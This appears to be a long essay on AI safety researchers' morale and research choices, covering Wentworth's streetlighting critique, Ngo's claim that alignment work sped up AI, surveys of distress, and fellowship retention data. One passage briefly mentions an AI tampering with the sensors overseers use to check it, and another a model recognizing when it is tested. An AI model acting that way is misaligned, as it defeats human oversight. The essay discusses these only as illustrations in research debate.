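Reduced saving is evidence that a researcher believes her forecast, or at least that she expects the world to change too much for a pension to matter. It isn't evidence that she has withdrawn from work to pursue enjoyment, because someone can stop saving and still work full time.

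It would help to know what the money was spent on. Suppose two researchers each withdraw $60,000 from their retirement accounts. One lives on it for a year while she does unpaid research that no funder would support, and the other spends the year surfing in Portugal. Their accounts look the same, but the first researcher has risked her financial security in old age to do the research.

Working hours are better evidence of hedonic retreat than saving or spending, but people also cut their hours for other reasons. A researcher who drops from 50 hours a week to five may be ill, burned out or caring for a new baby. If she also says that nothing can help and that she wants to enjoy the time she has left, hedonic retreat is the most likely explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if she were rested and healthy, and turned down a well-paid, part-time safety job because she no longer saw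 any point in it.

None of the safety researchers above matches that description. Soares and Hendrycks were leading organizations when they talked about their savings, and Bricken was still doing research. But journalists interviewed them because they were still prominent in the field, and were unlikely to interview someone who had quietly left it.

Even a real retreat may be temporary. If Mowshowitz is right that the fun runs out within about a year, some people will leave, travel, get bored and come back. A researcher and her colleagues might remember this as a sabbatical, but the difference depends on whether she expected to return when she left. If she gave away her books and told her friends that she was finished with AI, she had probably retreated, even if she came back within a year. She was probably just resting if she kept her professional contacts, read new papers and told her manager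 when she would return.

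## Judgements of research agendas: whether the field works on easy problems

Comfortable work is harder to document than a lack of retirement savings, because the researcher keeps her job, publishes papers and may sincerely believe that they help. Anyone who calls her work comfortable has to judge that it misses the main risk and guess why she chose it. Several critics have made both judgments about most of the field.

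### The streetlight

The best-known version of this criticism is alignment researcher John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). It starts with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers and activists do what he calls streetlighting, choosing easy problems over ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He had hoped the field would settle on good foundations and speed up, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead."

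His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each spends a few months on an alignment problem. Alice tries to get an AI to report what it knows even when humans can't check the answer, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Other people in her position burn out or lose their funding. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

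A field can shift quickly towards easy problems if people working on hard ones leave at a higher rate, even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and 40% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each year. After three years, about 11 and 36 remain, so about 77% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems.

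Wentworth thinks AI companies select in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race but also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while another has a theory that might permit racing if read generously. The executive adopts the second expert's theory, and his company then simplifies it into a version even more compatible with racing.

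Newcomers drift toward easy problems even before anyone has funded or rejected them, which selection doesn't explain. To explain it, Wentworth describes Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, much as a thief might tape a photograph of a full vault over the security camera. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

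Carol comes up with a justification afterward, and Wentworth lists four common ones. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that she is only trying to make useful progress on an easier version, or that her work is meant for near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. He thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question at all, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

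### The case for easy problems

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy, and refers readers to other posts for the arguments. He also admits that selection would favor easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. His two mechanisms therefore explain how a field could go wrong without showing that AI safety has done so.

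One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability." Under the logistic model, this can be true when few people are able to make progress on the hard problem. In the earlier example of an easy problem with a 90% chance of success and a hard one with a 1% chance, a small increase in the log-odds of solving the hard problem is worth about ten times as much as an equal increase for the easy one. But suppose that only one in twenty people who try the hard problem can make any progress, and that their work raises its log-odds by no more than Bob's work raises those of the easy problem. The average attempt on the hard problem is then worth at most about half as much as Bob's work.

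These figures also support what Alice did, since she learned from a few months on the hard problem whether she was likely to be the one in twenty. They don't support Bob's choice if Wentworth is right that debate won't matter, because even fast progress on an irrelevant problem has no value.

Other critics questioned whether Alice was right to give up. One called it massively overconfident to conclude from theoretical worst cases that debate and eliciting latent knowledge can't work, since nobody has proved them impossible. A method with known flaws might still work well enough alongside others, and people often decide that trial and error has failed when they have only reached the first obstacle.

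Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's account of them. One critic argued that if most lists of the hard problems are wrong, a researcher who insists on working on one may spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter. The critic guessed that researchers had lost as much to this kind of stubbornness as to choosing problems because they are easy. People who run experiments on existing models at least find out when they are wrong, while a theorist may not.

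Leo Gao, an AI researcher, argued that most work in any field is weak, often predictably so. He thought at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contributed nothing toward AGI, yet AI was advancing alarmingly fast. Someone who judged AI by its typical paper would have missed the few that mattered. Skeptics had for years dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that missed the real problem of intelligence. Many academics disliked the paper on GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper that showed how performance improves with scale.

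Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work also attracts the most people and imitation. His test for a piece of research was whether it would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem and much else had changed. Gao thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might pass this test. Wentworth largely agreed, and said the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

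That estimate strengthens the case for easier work. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, humans won't have time to finish a program that needs decades. Their best contribution may be to make the first automated researchers reliable enough to continue it, which is the third of Carol's justifications. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes.

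Wentworth rejects this plan. He thinks existing work on supervising AI is basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than humans, even indirectly. A reader found this hard to understand, because anyone who hands alignment research to AI will need some way to oversee it and will want to know how each method fails. They disagree about whether people could recognize good alignment research if an AI produced it. If people could, Carol's work on near-term systems may be the most valuable thing she can do, but otherwise it may only make them overconfident.

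Wentworth blames the problem mainly on university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks recruit ordinary science undergraduates who lack the skill to see a way into the hard problems. So he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc instead. A commenter with figures from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked below personal recommendations, posts on X, courses, LessWrong and career advice as a source of applicants. These figures count strongly against his account of recruitment, but they don't show whether the professionals can make progress on the hard problems, which was his larger point.

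### Guessing at motives

Wentworth says that people who flinch will always find a justification, and that if someone argues them out of it they will promptly find another. This is a further weakness of the flinching model, because a researcher who carefully compared her options and chose near-term systems would give the same explanation as Carol. If every explanation is treated as a sign of flinching, she can't show that she didn't flinch by explaining her choice.

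Wentworth knows this is unfair. He apologizes to the people he describes, tells them they aren't his audience, and says he will refer anyone who defends their work to his other posts. One reviewer called the post "armchair psychologizing" and said it was their least favorite kind of LessWrong post. Another reader replied with a parody about a physicist turned alignment researcher, also called John, who needs to believe that only physicists do real work because his own program has no contact with experiments. The parody works because people can invent flattering or unflattering motives for theoretical work as easily as for any other work.

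When a reader asked whether anyone really flinches from hard problems this way, another replied that researchers had been more honest about it five years earlier. According to this reply, they had said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI safety. A third reader, who had met between 100 and 200 people in the field over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing tractable or comfortable things. Both accounts are memories and impressions from people who already agreed with much of the post, but the earlier one reports reasons that researchers gave themselves.

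Researchers' incentives are easier to confirm than whether they flinch from hard problems, which requires guessing what they are thinking. A junior researcher described becoming much happier after dropping a "paper grind" mindset, and said they would have dropped it sooner if they hadn't depended on short grants that required visible progress. A defender of MATS conceded that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of secure funding to explore. Both accounts fit the selection model.

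Another commenter, who shared Wentworth's worries, thought he and his allies kept repeating one general objection, often apparently without reading the papers they dismissed. In this commenter's experience, researchers were often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and some changed direction. If so, outsiders can test for flinching without guessing at motives. They can bring a researcher a specific objection, explain it in terms of her results, and see what she does over the next few months. If she changes her experiment or gives an answer her critics can check, she is probably not just protecting a pleasant job.

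A researcher's enjoyment is weak evidence that she has chosen comfortable work. A more favorable reviewer praised the flinching model but thought people with good enough taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the problem. A researcher who loves her work may have found the right topic for her. A better test is whether she would still choose it if she learned that it didn't bear on the risk.

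### When safety work speeds up AI

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) makes the more serious accusation that alignment researchers, through supposedly practical work, helped build the technology they feared. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and includes himself in the criticism.

Around 2018, Christiano and others proposed ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too complex to check directly. Their later engineering work was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. Ngo sees little difference between this work and what a far-sighted person would have done just to make AI more capable. He also remembers a colleague presenting WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet, as an alignment project, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things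 up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

If Ngo is right, this work had a negative α. Christiano disputes the history and thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Ngo replies that human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times as large trained without it. That is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but it doesn't show how popular a chatbot without RLHF would have been, or how soon another company would have released one.

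Ngo thinks the reasoning went wrong because there are so many possible futures that a clever person can nearly always find one in which her preferred project helps. For example, people argued that faster progress now would leave less room for a dangerous jump later, and then applied this argument to whatever input they wanted to speed up. He suspects that many of them wanted to influence events in a way that felt important, and that highly influential work tends to come with money, prestige and access to power. He says it is hard to know what led any particular person to accept an argument. His best evidence on motives is his discovery that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, which he thinks he did because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

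A reader of Ngo's series suggested a simpler explanation: capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so people who worked on both made more progress on capabilities. If so, there may have been no better route, and therefore no mistake. This resembles Bob's story in that researchers continued with whatever was working, but the outcome was worse.

In a list quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo names building automated alignment researchers among the strategies likely to repeat earlier mistakes. He sees it as relabeled capabilities research, while the defenders of near-term work see it as the only way to finish in time.

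### What researchers said in 2024

If many researchers do comfortable work, some of them should doubt that their field will succeed and favor its most popular topics anyway. In early 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research, found something like this in a survey of about 125 alignment researchers (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, 2024). The most common response to the statement that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI was "somewhat disagree." AE Studio later said that fewer than one in ten, or about a dozen people at most, believed current methods would succeed in time.

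The respondents also rated research directions. They were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Practical methods for controlling models came next, then plans to have AI solve the problem, then theory. When AE Studio asked them what their colleagues would say, they predicted this order accurately.

AE Studio suspected that researchers favored evaluations and interpretability because they could make more "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious" progress there in the short term. This was a guess about motives based on ratings. The company also had a stake, which it acknowledged in the report, because it pursues neglected approaches and expected most of them to fall into the unpopular theory category. By November it was less tentative, writing in *Science advances one funeral at a time* that many researchers "naturally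 gravitate" toward safer topics because they care about their careers. The post compared people with unusual ideas to scientists whose colleagues had wrongly ridiculed them, and ended by inviting such people to work with AE Studio. A commenter pointed out that for each of these scientists there were several others whose exciting ideas experts had correctly rejected.

The ratings can also be explained without assuming that researchers prefer easy work. A researcher can think interpretability is the most promising of several approaches and still expect all of them to fail, just as a doctor can recommend the best available drug for a disease that usually kills. Evaluations may also help without solving alignment, because they can give governments evidence of danger. More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and they would have good reason to value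 evaluations for this.

Wentworth and AE Studio disagree about which research avoids the hard problem. AE Studio listed interpretability among the popular topics that might be a dead end, while Wentworth considered it much closer to what a healthy field would look like. Critics who agree that most researchers are avoiding the hard problem can therefore mean different researchers.

The sample was also unusual. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. Members of AI Safety Camp, a training program that needed money at the time, shared the survey among themselves, and 37 of the 93 donations went to it. One person who filled it out for the donation wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. A critic who had abandoned the survey halfway through expected it to attract junior people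 with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Most were therefore probably working researchers, though probably not the field's leading ones. The majority were under 30.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, and many of them would probably answer differently today.

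### Whether pessimism causes the drift

Neither of the mechanisms Wentworth describes requires a researcher to be pessimistic. Bob is hopeful, and his small successes keep him that way. Carol flinches because she can't see how to start, which could also happen to someone with a P(doom) of 2%. The researchers Ngo describes wanted influence and had high hopes for what they could do with it.

Scientists in other fields also complain of a drift toward easy problems. In a 2015 Pew survey cited in The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system*, 69% of scientists from a large American association said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington, interviewed for FQxI's *Risky Business*, blames funders, who judge research before anyone has done it and so prefer projects likely to succeed. As an example,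 he cites a European program for high-risk research that boasted of major advances in 80% of its projects. These pressures would push AI safety toward easy problems even if its researchers weren't pessimistic.

Optimism can also lead researchers to work on easier problems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. A researcher who agrees with him has good reason to work on the flaws of current models. An outsider who read only her publications couldn't tell whether she shared his view or was a pessimist who had given up on harder problems.

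Wentworth had been relatively optimistic because he expected the field to mature, but he lost that hope when he saw what people were working on. In his case, the field's choice of problems led to pessimism, rather than the reverse. A survey might find that pessimists are especially likely to describe the field as streetlighting, but this wouldn't show that they do more of it themselves.

One commenter, a theorist whom MIRI had once supported, did describe a way for despair to cause the drift. When MIRI essentially declared defeat, the commenter wrote, many people concluded that all research like MIRI's was doomed. The commenter added that MIRI's pessimism also sapped motivation and led people to think that if MIRI was right they would die anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong. This is the convenient assumption that Yudkowsky warned against in the "Death With Dignity" post. The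 people who made it wouldn't necessarily be pessimists, since it lets them stay hopeful. If the commenter is right, a small group's despair could push a much larger group toward easier work without raising the larger group's estimates of P(doom).

The 2024 respondents don't seem desperate. They were significantly more hopeful about making real progress on alignment before AGI than they had predicted their colleagues would be, and AE Studio described them as at least not pessimistic. But a minority could have lost hope and settled into easy work without changing the averages much. AE Studio published its anonymized data, so anyone could check whether people who strongly disagreed that the field was on track rated evaluations higher than those who only somewhat disagreed. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether their doubts about the field came before their preference for evaluations.

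Showing that pessimism causes the drift would require following the same researchers over time. A study could ask 200 researchers twice a year for their P(doom), how much they think their own work helps, and what they are working on. Judges who hadn't seen the first two answers would rate how directly each project addressed the risk. The judges would need to hold differing views on research agendas, because Wentworth and AE Studio would give interpretability different scores. If pessimism matters, researchers whose P(doom) rose should later move to easier projects more often than colleagues with the same employer and grant length whose P(doom) did not change.

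A funder could also test the rival explanation by randomly assigning applicants one-year or five-year grants. If the people with five-year grants took on harder problems whatever their P(doom), job security would be the better explanation. If the pessimists among them still chose easy problems, despair would look more important. A laboratory experiment on streetlighting can isolate the effect of having an easy option, but it can't show whether fear of extinction strengthens that effect.

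### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Outsiders can learn more from a team's explanation of its change of direction than from ratings and guesses. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed its approach over the past year. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks, working out in detail how they produce their answers. It now works on problems that are directly on the path to safe AGI and suit its skills, and it measures progress on "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It starts each task with simple methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designs more complicated ones only when those fail. It still allows curiosity-driven work, within a time limit and with a proxy task as a check at the end.

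Someone who shares Wentworth's suspicions could say that the whole team flinched from a hard problem, turned to easier tasks and then wrote a justification. But Carol turns away within seconds, and people who give up after years of serious attempts have learned something about the problem that she hasn't. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda, who had helped to found the field, told him that its most ambitious vision was probably dead, because he no longer saw a way to understand reliably and in depth what AIs are thinking.

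The team's change of direction shows several signs of being reasoned. The evidence came partly from outside the team and had nothing to do with its mood. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on a Claude model's ability to recognize when it was being tested, where steering, a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity, gave better results than more complex methods. The team also named the option it rejected and explained why it expected less from it. The size of the change seems about right too, since the team dropped the one ambition that the evidence was against and kept its skills and its interest in the inside of models.

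Google DeepMind published its explanation after the team had already been changing for a year, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether each piece of evidence came before the decision it supports. Dated notes from inside the team could show the order of events.

The team's own rule would also lead it back toward more ambitious methods if simple methods kept failing on proxy tasks that matter and a detailed understanding of the network succeeded. This works only if the proxy tasks are good. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that they will crowd out understanding, because only research that beats a simple baseline on a measurable task will survive. A deep theory might fail that test every year until it was complete.

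A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and doubted that researchers can say in advance how their most important discoveries will help. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. But they didn't have a deadline, and we rarely hear about the people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. The commenter's advice suits someone who expects AGI in 2050 much better than someone who expects it in 2028.

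Proxy tasks also steer research toward what is easy to measure, so the team could have reasoned well and still chosen the wrong problems. That would be an error of judgment that had little to do with despair. Like MIRI's leaders before they turned to policy, Nanda lost hope in a method but kept trying to reduce the risk.

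## Surveys and career records: how many lose hope and how many leave

Essays and interviews show that some people in AI safety lose hope, but not how many. The best attempt to measure this is a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg's psychology organization. About 80 people working on AI safety, existential risk, animal welfare and other large problems described how the work affects them. According to *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), 29% reported hopelessness or depression, 59% burnout and 68% difficulty switching off from work. Psychological difficulties had led 45% to consider cutting back or leaving, and 52% said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness.

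### What the 29% includes

Respondents ticked the difficulties they had experienced on a list, and the median person ticked six. Hopelessness and depression shared one item, so the 29% who ticked it include people who were depressed but still had hope for their cause. It is also unclear what respondents felt hopeless about, which could have been human extinction, factory farming or repeated job rejections.

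Greenberg told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that very few respondents seemed to have major depressive disorder or generalized anxiety disorder. But a calm pessimist who has concluded that nothing will help might not have ticked the item. The published percentages also combine AI safety workers with farm animal campaigners, and pessimists with optimists.

Clearer Thinking recruited respondents through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The invitation described the survey as being about "psychological challenges," which probably pushed the percentages up, because people who had struggled had more reason to spend ten minutes on it. It also welcomed people who used to do such work, so a few respondents may have left in despair, but anyone who had stopped reading the forum would have missed it.

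Even a random sample of 80 people would have a wide margin of error. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For p = 0.29 and n = 80, the margin is 1.96 × 0.051, or about 10 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 19% or 39%. Because some questions were optional and some people dropped out, the number of answers ranged from about 60 to 110, which gives margins of roughly 8 to 13 points. These margins don't include bias from self-selection, which a larger sample recruited in the same way wouldn't fix.

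### Thinking about leaving

Disengagement, as defined here, requires both hopelessness and a large drop in effort. About 23 of the 80 respondents were hopeless or depressed, and about 36 had considered cutting back or leaving. The overlap could be anywhere from none to all of the 23, or 0% to 29% of respondents. It would be 13% if hopelessness and thoughts of leaving were unrelated, and it is probably higher because unhappy people have more reason to think about quitting.

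Perhaps few of the people who consider leaving actually leave. A researcher who spent one weekend wondering whether to go part-time counts toward the 45%, even if she never thought about it again.

Cutting back can also increase a researcher's output. Greenberg treats output as roughly time × efficiency × importance. If a researcher goes from 60 hours a week to 50 and works 25% more efficiently because she is rested, her output rises by about 4%. She would count toward the 45%, but her decision would be reasoned reprioritization.

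The most common complaint, difficulty switching off, is nearly the opposite of disengagement. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough." 80,000 Hours' interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described patients in a constant low-grade state of emergency, which often turned into burnout over the years. Some of these patients work intensely until they crash, then recover and do it again. The same researcher could therefore appear obsessive or disengaged depending on when they answered a survey.

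Some respondents said they became less anxious once they started concrete work on the problem. If that is common, quitting may do little to relieve dread, and some people who leave because they feel hopeless may feel worse afterward.

### Insecure jobs or fear of extinction

The survey's percentages look high, but other demanding careers are hard on people too. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter compared them with figures for doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD).

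| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Closest figure for early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 49% of PhD students reported a long-hours culture at their university |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% or 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, in two different studies |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area were severely lonely |
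| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% or 27% had symptoms of depression, in two different studies |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of about 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The academic figures are secondhand, because the commenter had an AI model collect them, and they come from studies that asked different questions. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than meeting a clinical questionnaire's threshold for a disorder, so the gap between 54% and 17% means little. The Berlin researchers answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were lonely. The questions in the last row are the most similar, though the postdocs' question seems stricter because it leaves out cutting back. If the 51% figure is right, postdocs think about leaving at least as often as people who work on extinction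 and animal suffering.

The commenter suspected that AI safety has mostly reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. People in the field may overlook this explanation for their distress because it is more flattering to be distressed about the fate of the world than about not having a permanent contract.

A reader thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. Academia is notorious for bad pay, a surplus of PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be the cause, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

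This reply assumes that jobs in AI safety are secure, but they often aren't for newcomers. The commenter cited an estimate that AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, and a forecast that training programs would offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026. The staff estimate is probably too low, and one person can take several places in a year. Still, the field seems to be training many more people than it can hire.

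Trainees' worries fit this explanation. Near the end of a four-month extension of its program in 2024, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, asked participants what they were unsure about. Sixteen replied. At least 60% worried about whether they were qualified for technical jobs and about how few AI safety jobs there were. No more than 30%, or four people, had doubts such as whether "alignment is unsolvable". The questions were about career plans, though, so answers about careers were to be expected. In a separate MATS survey that year, one former participant had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

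Low pay is a less convincing explanation, at least at MATS. The program said its summer 2026 participants would receive $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals.

Fear of catastrophe probably explains other parts of the survey better. A short contract seems unlikely to cause fear of death, which 22% of respondents reported. A senior program manager in the field thought that burnout could be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it difficult to stop. Another reader argued that the same belief in high stakes makes people both hardworking and anxious. On that view, much of the distress comes with extra effort, which fits the 68% who couldn't switch off.

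Insecure jobs may explain much of newcomers' self-doubt and many of their thoughts of leaving, while the stakes make it harder for everyone to rest. Greenberg's respondents were mostly 25 to 45 and had usually worked in their field for less than ten years, so many were at the stage when both problems are likely. A survey could separate the two causes by comparing permanent staff and people on short grants who have a similar P(doom). If the permanent staff were just as hopeless, job insecurity couldn't be the main reason for the hopelessness.

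### How many stay in the field

Career records show what people did after they considered leaving. In an announcement for its summer 2026 program, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. This suggests that the other 20% had left the field, had never found a job in it or were doing something only loosely related to it.

Other counts give similar percentages, but they miss many people. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs answered a MATS survey about their careers. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. The other 54% of alumni, about 85 people, didn't answer the survey.

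Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging by eye who counted, and warned readers to treat it as rough. Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship, which could raise the figure if Clay counted them.

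The bigger problem is that Clay could find only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni. It found 218 people from MATS, while the program itself counted 446. One reader thought that some of the missing alumni had probably left AI safety and removed the program from their profiles because it meant little to their new employers. Others may be senior researchers who removed it to avoid messages from strangers, though the reader thought this less likely.

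If alumni who leave AI safety are less likely to list the fellowship on their profiles, a count based on those profiles could miss many departures. Suppose 600 of 1,000 alumni stay in the field and 400 leave. If 360 of those who stay list the fellowship, but only 90 of those who leave do, the profiles will show 360 of 450 people, or 80%, still in the field, although only 60% of all alumni stayed.

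MATS also followed up 18 of the 36 participants in the 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% (three people) were unemployed. Even if the 18 had been a random sample from a much larger group, the true unemployment rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 41%. Five months is also too short for most people to lose faith in a field they have just joined.

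The range of possible answers is wide if the missing people could all have stayed or all have left.

| Record | People counted | Share still doing AI safety work | Possible share among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% to 90% |
| Clay's profiles, if they cover half of all alumni | 647 of about 1,300 | 80% | 40% to 90% |
| MATS follow-up, 2024 | 18 of 36 | 83% | 42% to 92% |

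For example, if everyone who didn't answer the 2024 survey had left, only 56 of about 157 alumni (36%) were still doing alignment research. The truth is very unlikely to be at either end of these ranges, because some people with good jobs in AI safety are too busy to answer surveys, and some who left are happy to say so. But the true share is probably below the reported one, because people who stayed have more reason to answer. In an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS warns that the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

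Even a correct retention rate may hide unstable careers. In Clay's data, 11.1% of people did another fellowship after the one that brought them into the dataset. At ERA, one of the nine programs, the figure was 20.2%. The commenter who compared AI safety with academia took this as a sign that many people move between temporary positions instead of settling into permanent ones. Others saw no problem, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three. But someone who has done three fellowships because nobody offered her a job still counts as retained, even though she may be close to giving up.

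### From departures to despair

The number of people who left AI safety in despair can't exceed the number who left for any reason. If MATS's 80% retention figure is accurate and covers everyone who graduated before 2025, at most 20% of those alumni had left in despair. If retention was as low as the 36% in the table, the maximum would be 64%.

Some people clearly left for other reasons, so the real share must be below the limit. MATS attributes its three cases of unemployment partly to the shortage of safety positions, and at least one of the three had hoped to join a leading AI company. People who train newcomers also describe others leaving because of a bad manager or because a move didn't suit their partner. One participant in a 2026 residency in the San Francisco Bay Area had been fairly sure about making a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out within the summer and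 returned to a more conventional path. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause. The participant had always found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and now colleagues, housemates and party guests all wanted to talk about AI.

Nobody has asked a representative group of former AI safety workers why they left, so the share who left mainly because of hopelessness is unknown. Suppose that 20% of alumni have left. If hopelessness was the main reason for a quarter of them, then 5% of all alumni left for that reason. If it was the main reason for only one in twenty, then 1% did.

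The limit is also much looser for pessimists than for alumni in general. In the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, about a quarter put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or higher. If the same share of MATS alumni are that pessimistic, and everyone who left was one of them, then the 20% of alumni who left would make up 80% of the pessimists. This is an extreme case, but it can't be ruled out from the career records, which don't include anyone's P(doom).

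The limit doesn't apply to people who cut back without leaving. MATS would still correctly count a researcher who lost hope and dropped to two days a week as working directly in AI safety. The 45% in Greenberg's survey doesn't show how many people cut back, because it includes everyone who considered either leaving or working shorter hours, whether or not they did so.

MATS alumni also don't represent the field's veterans well. Those who graduated before 2025 had joined within the previous few years, often after a competitive application, and MATS reports that the extension's participants were excited to continue their research. Someone who has worked on alignment since 2005 and watched several research programs fail may be much more likely to despair. She may also be less likely to leave, because her friends, reputation and skills are all in the field.

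All of these figures also predate the autumn of 2026, when several forecasters moved their timelines much earlier. Greenberg discussed his results in June, and most of the career data are older. Researchers who were hopeful when they answered either survey might answer differently now, although shorter timelines could also lead people who were thinking of leaving to stay for what they see as the decisive years.

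### What a retention rate leaves out

Retention figures can't show whether the people who stayed are doing comfortable work. An engineer who refines tests of chatbot politeness and a colleague who works on detecting deception by superhuman systems both count as successes. If half of the people who stayed were doing comfortable work, the retention rate would still be 80%.

High retention could be a sign of comfortable work. If John Wentworth is right that people who take on hard problems are more likely to leave, a program that steered everyone toward easy problems might keep more of its alumni in the field. This doesn't mean MATS does so, but a rise in retention from 80% to 90% wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

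Hedonic retreat is almost as hard to see in these records. In the 2024 MATS survey, 29% of respondents described themselves as independent alignment researchers. Many were probably working very hard, but had no employer who could confirm their hours. Someone who had lost hope and spent most of the week climbing could truthfully have described herself the same way if she still ran experiments one day a week.

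Career records can also make committed people look as if they have left. One respondent to the 2024 survey had a postdoc on other topics but kept thinking about alignment in their spare time. Anyone judging by employer would conclude that this person had left the field. A lawyer who leaves a technical fellowship to draft AI legislation might look the same, depending on how broadly one defines AI safety.

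A training program could produce a much better count by choosing 100 former participants at random and tracing nearly all of them, including those who never answer its emails. It could record each person's P(doom) when they join, then ask every year about their hours and current work. Those who had left could choose several reasons and say which mattered most. If 20 of the 100 had left and three of them gave hopelessness as the main reason, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% range from about 1% to 9%. An independent interviewer would probably get franker answers than the program's own staff, who may be deciding whether to give the same people another grant or a reference.

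## Experiments and studies of other people who expect a short future

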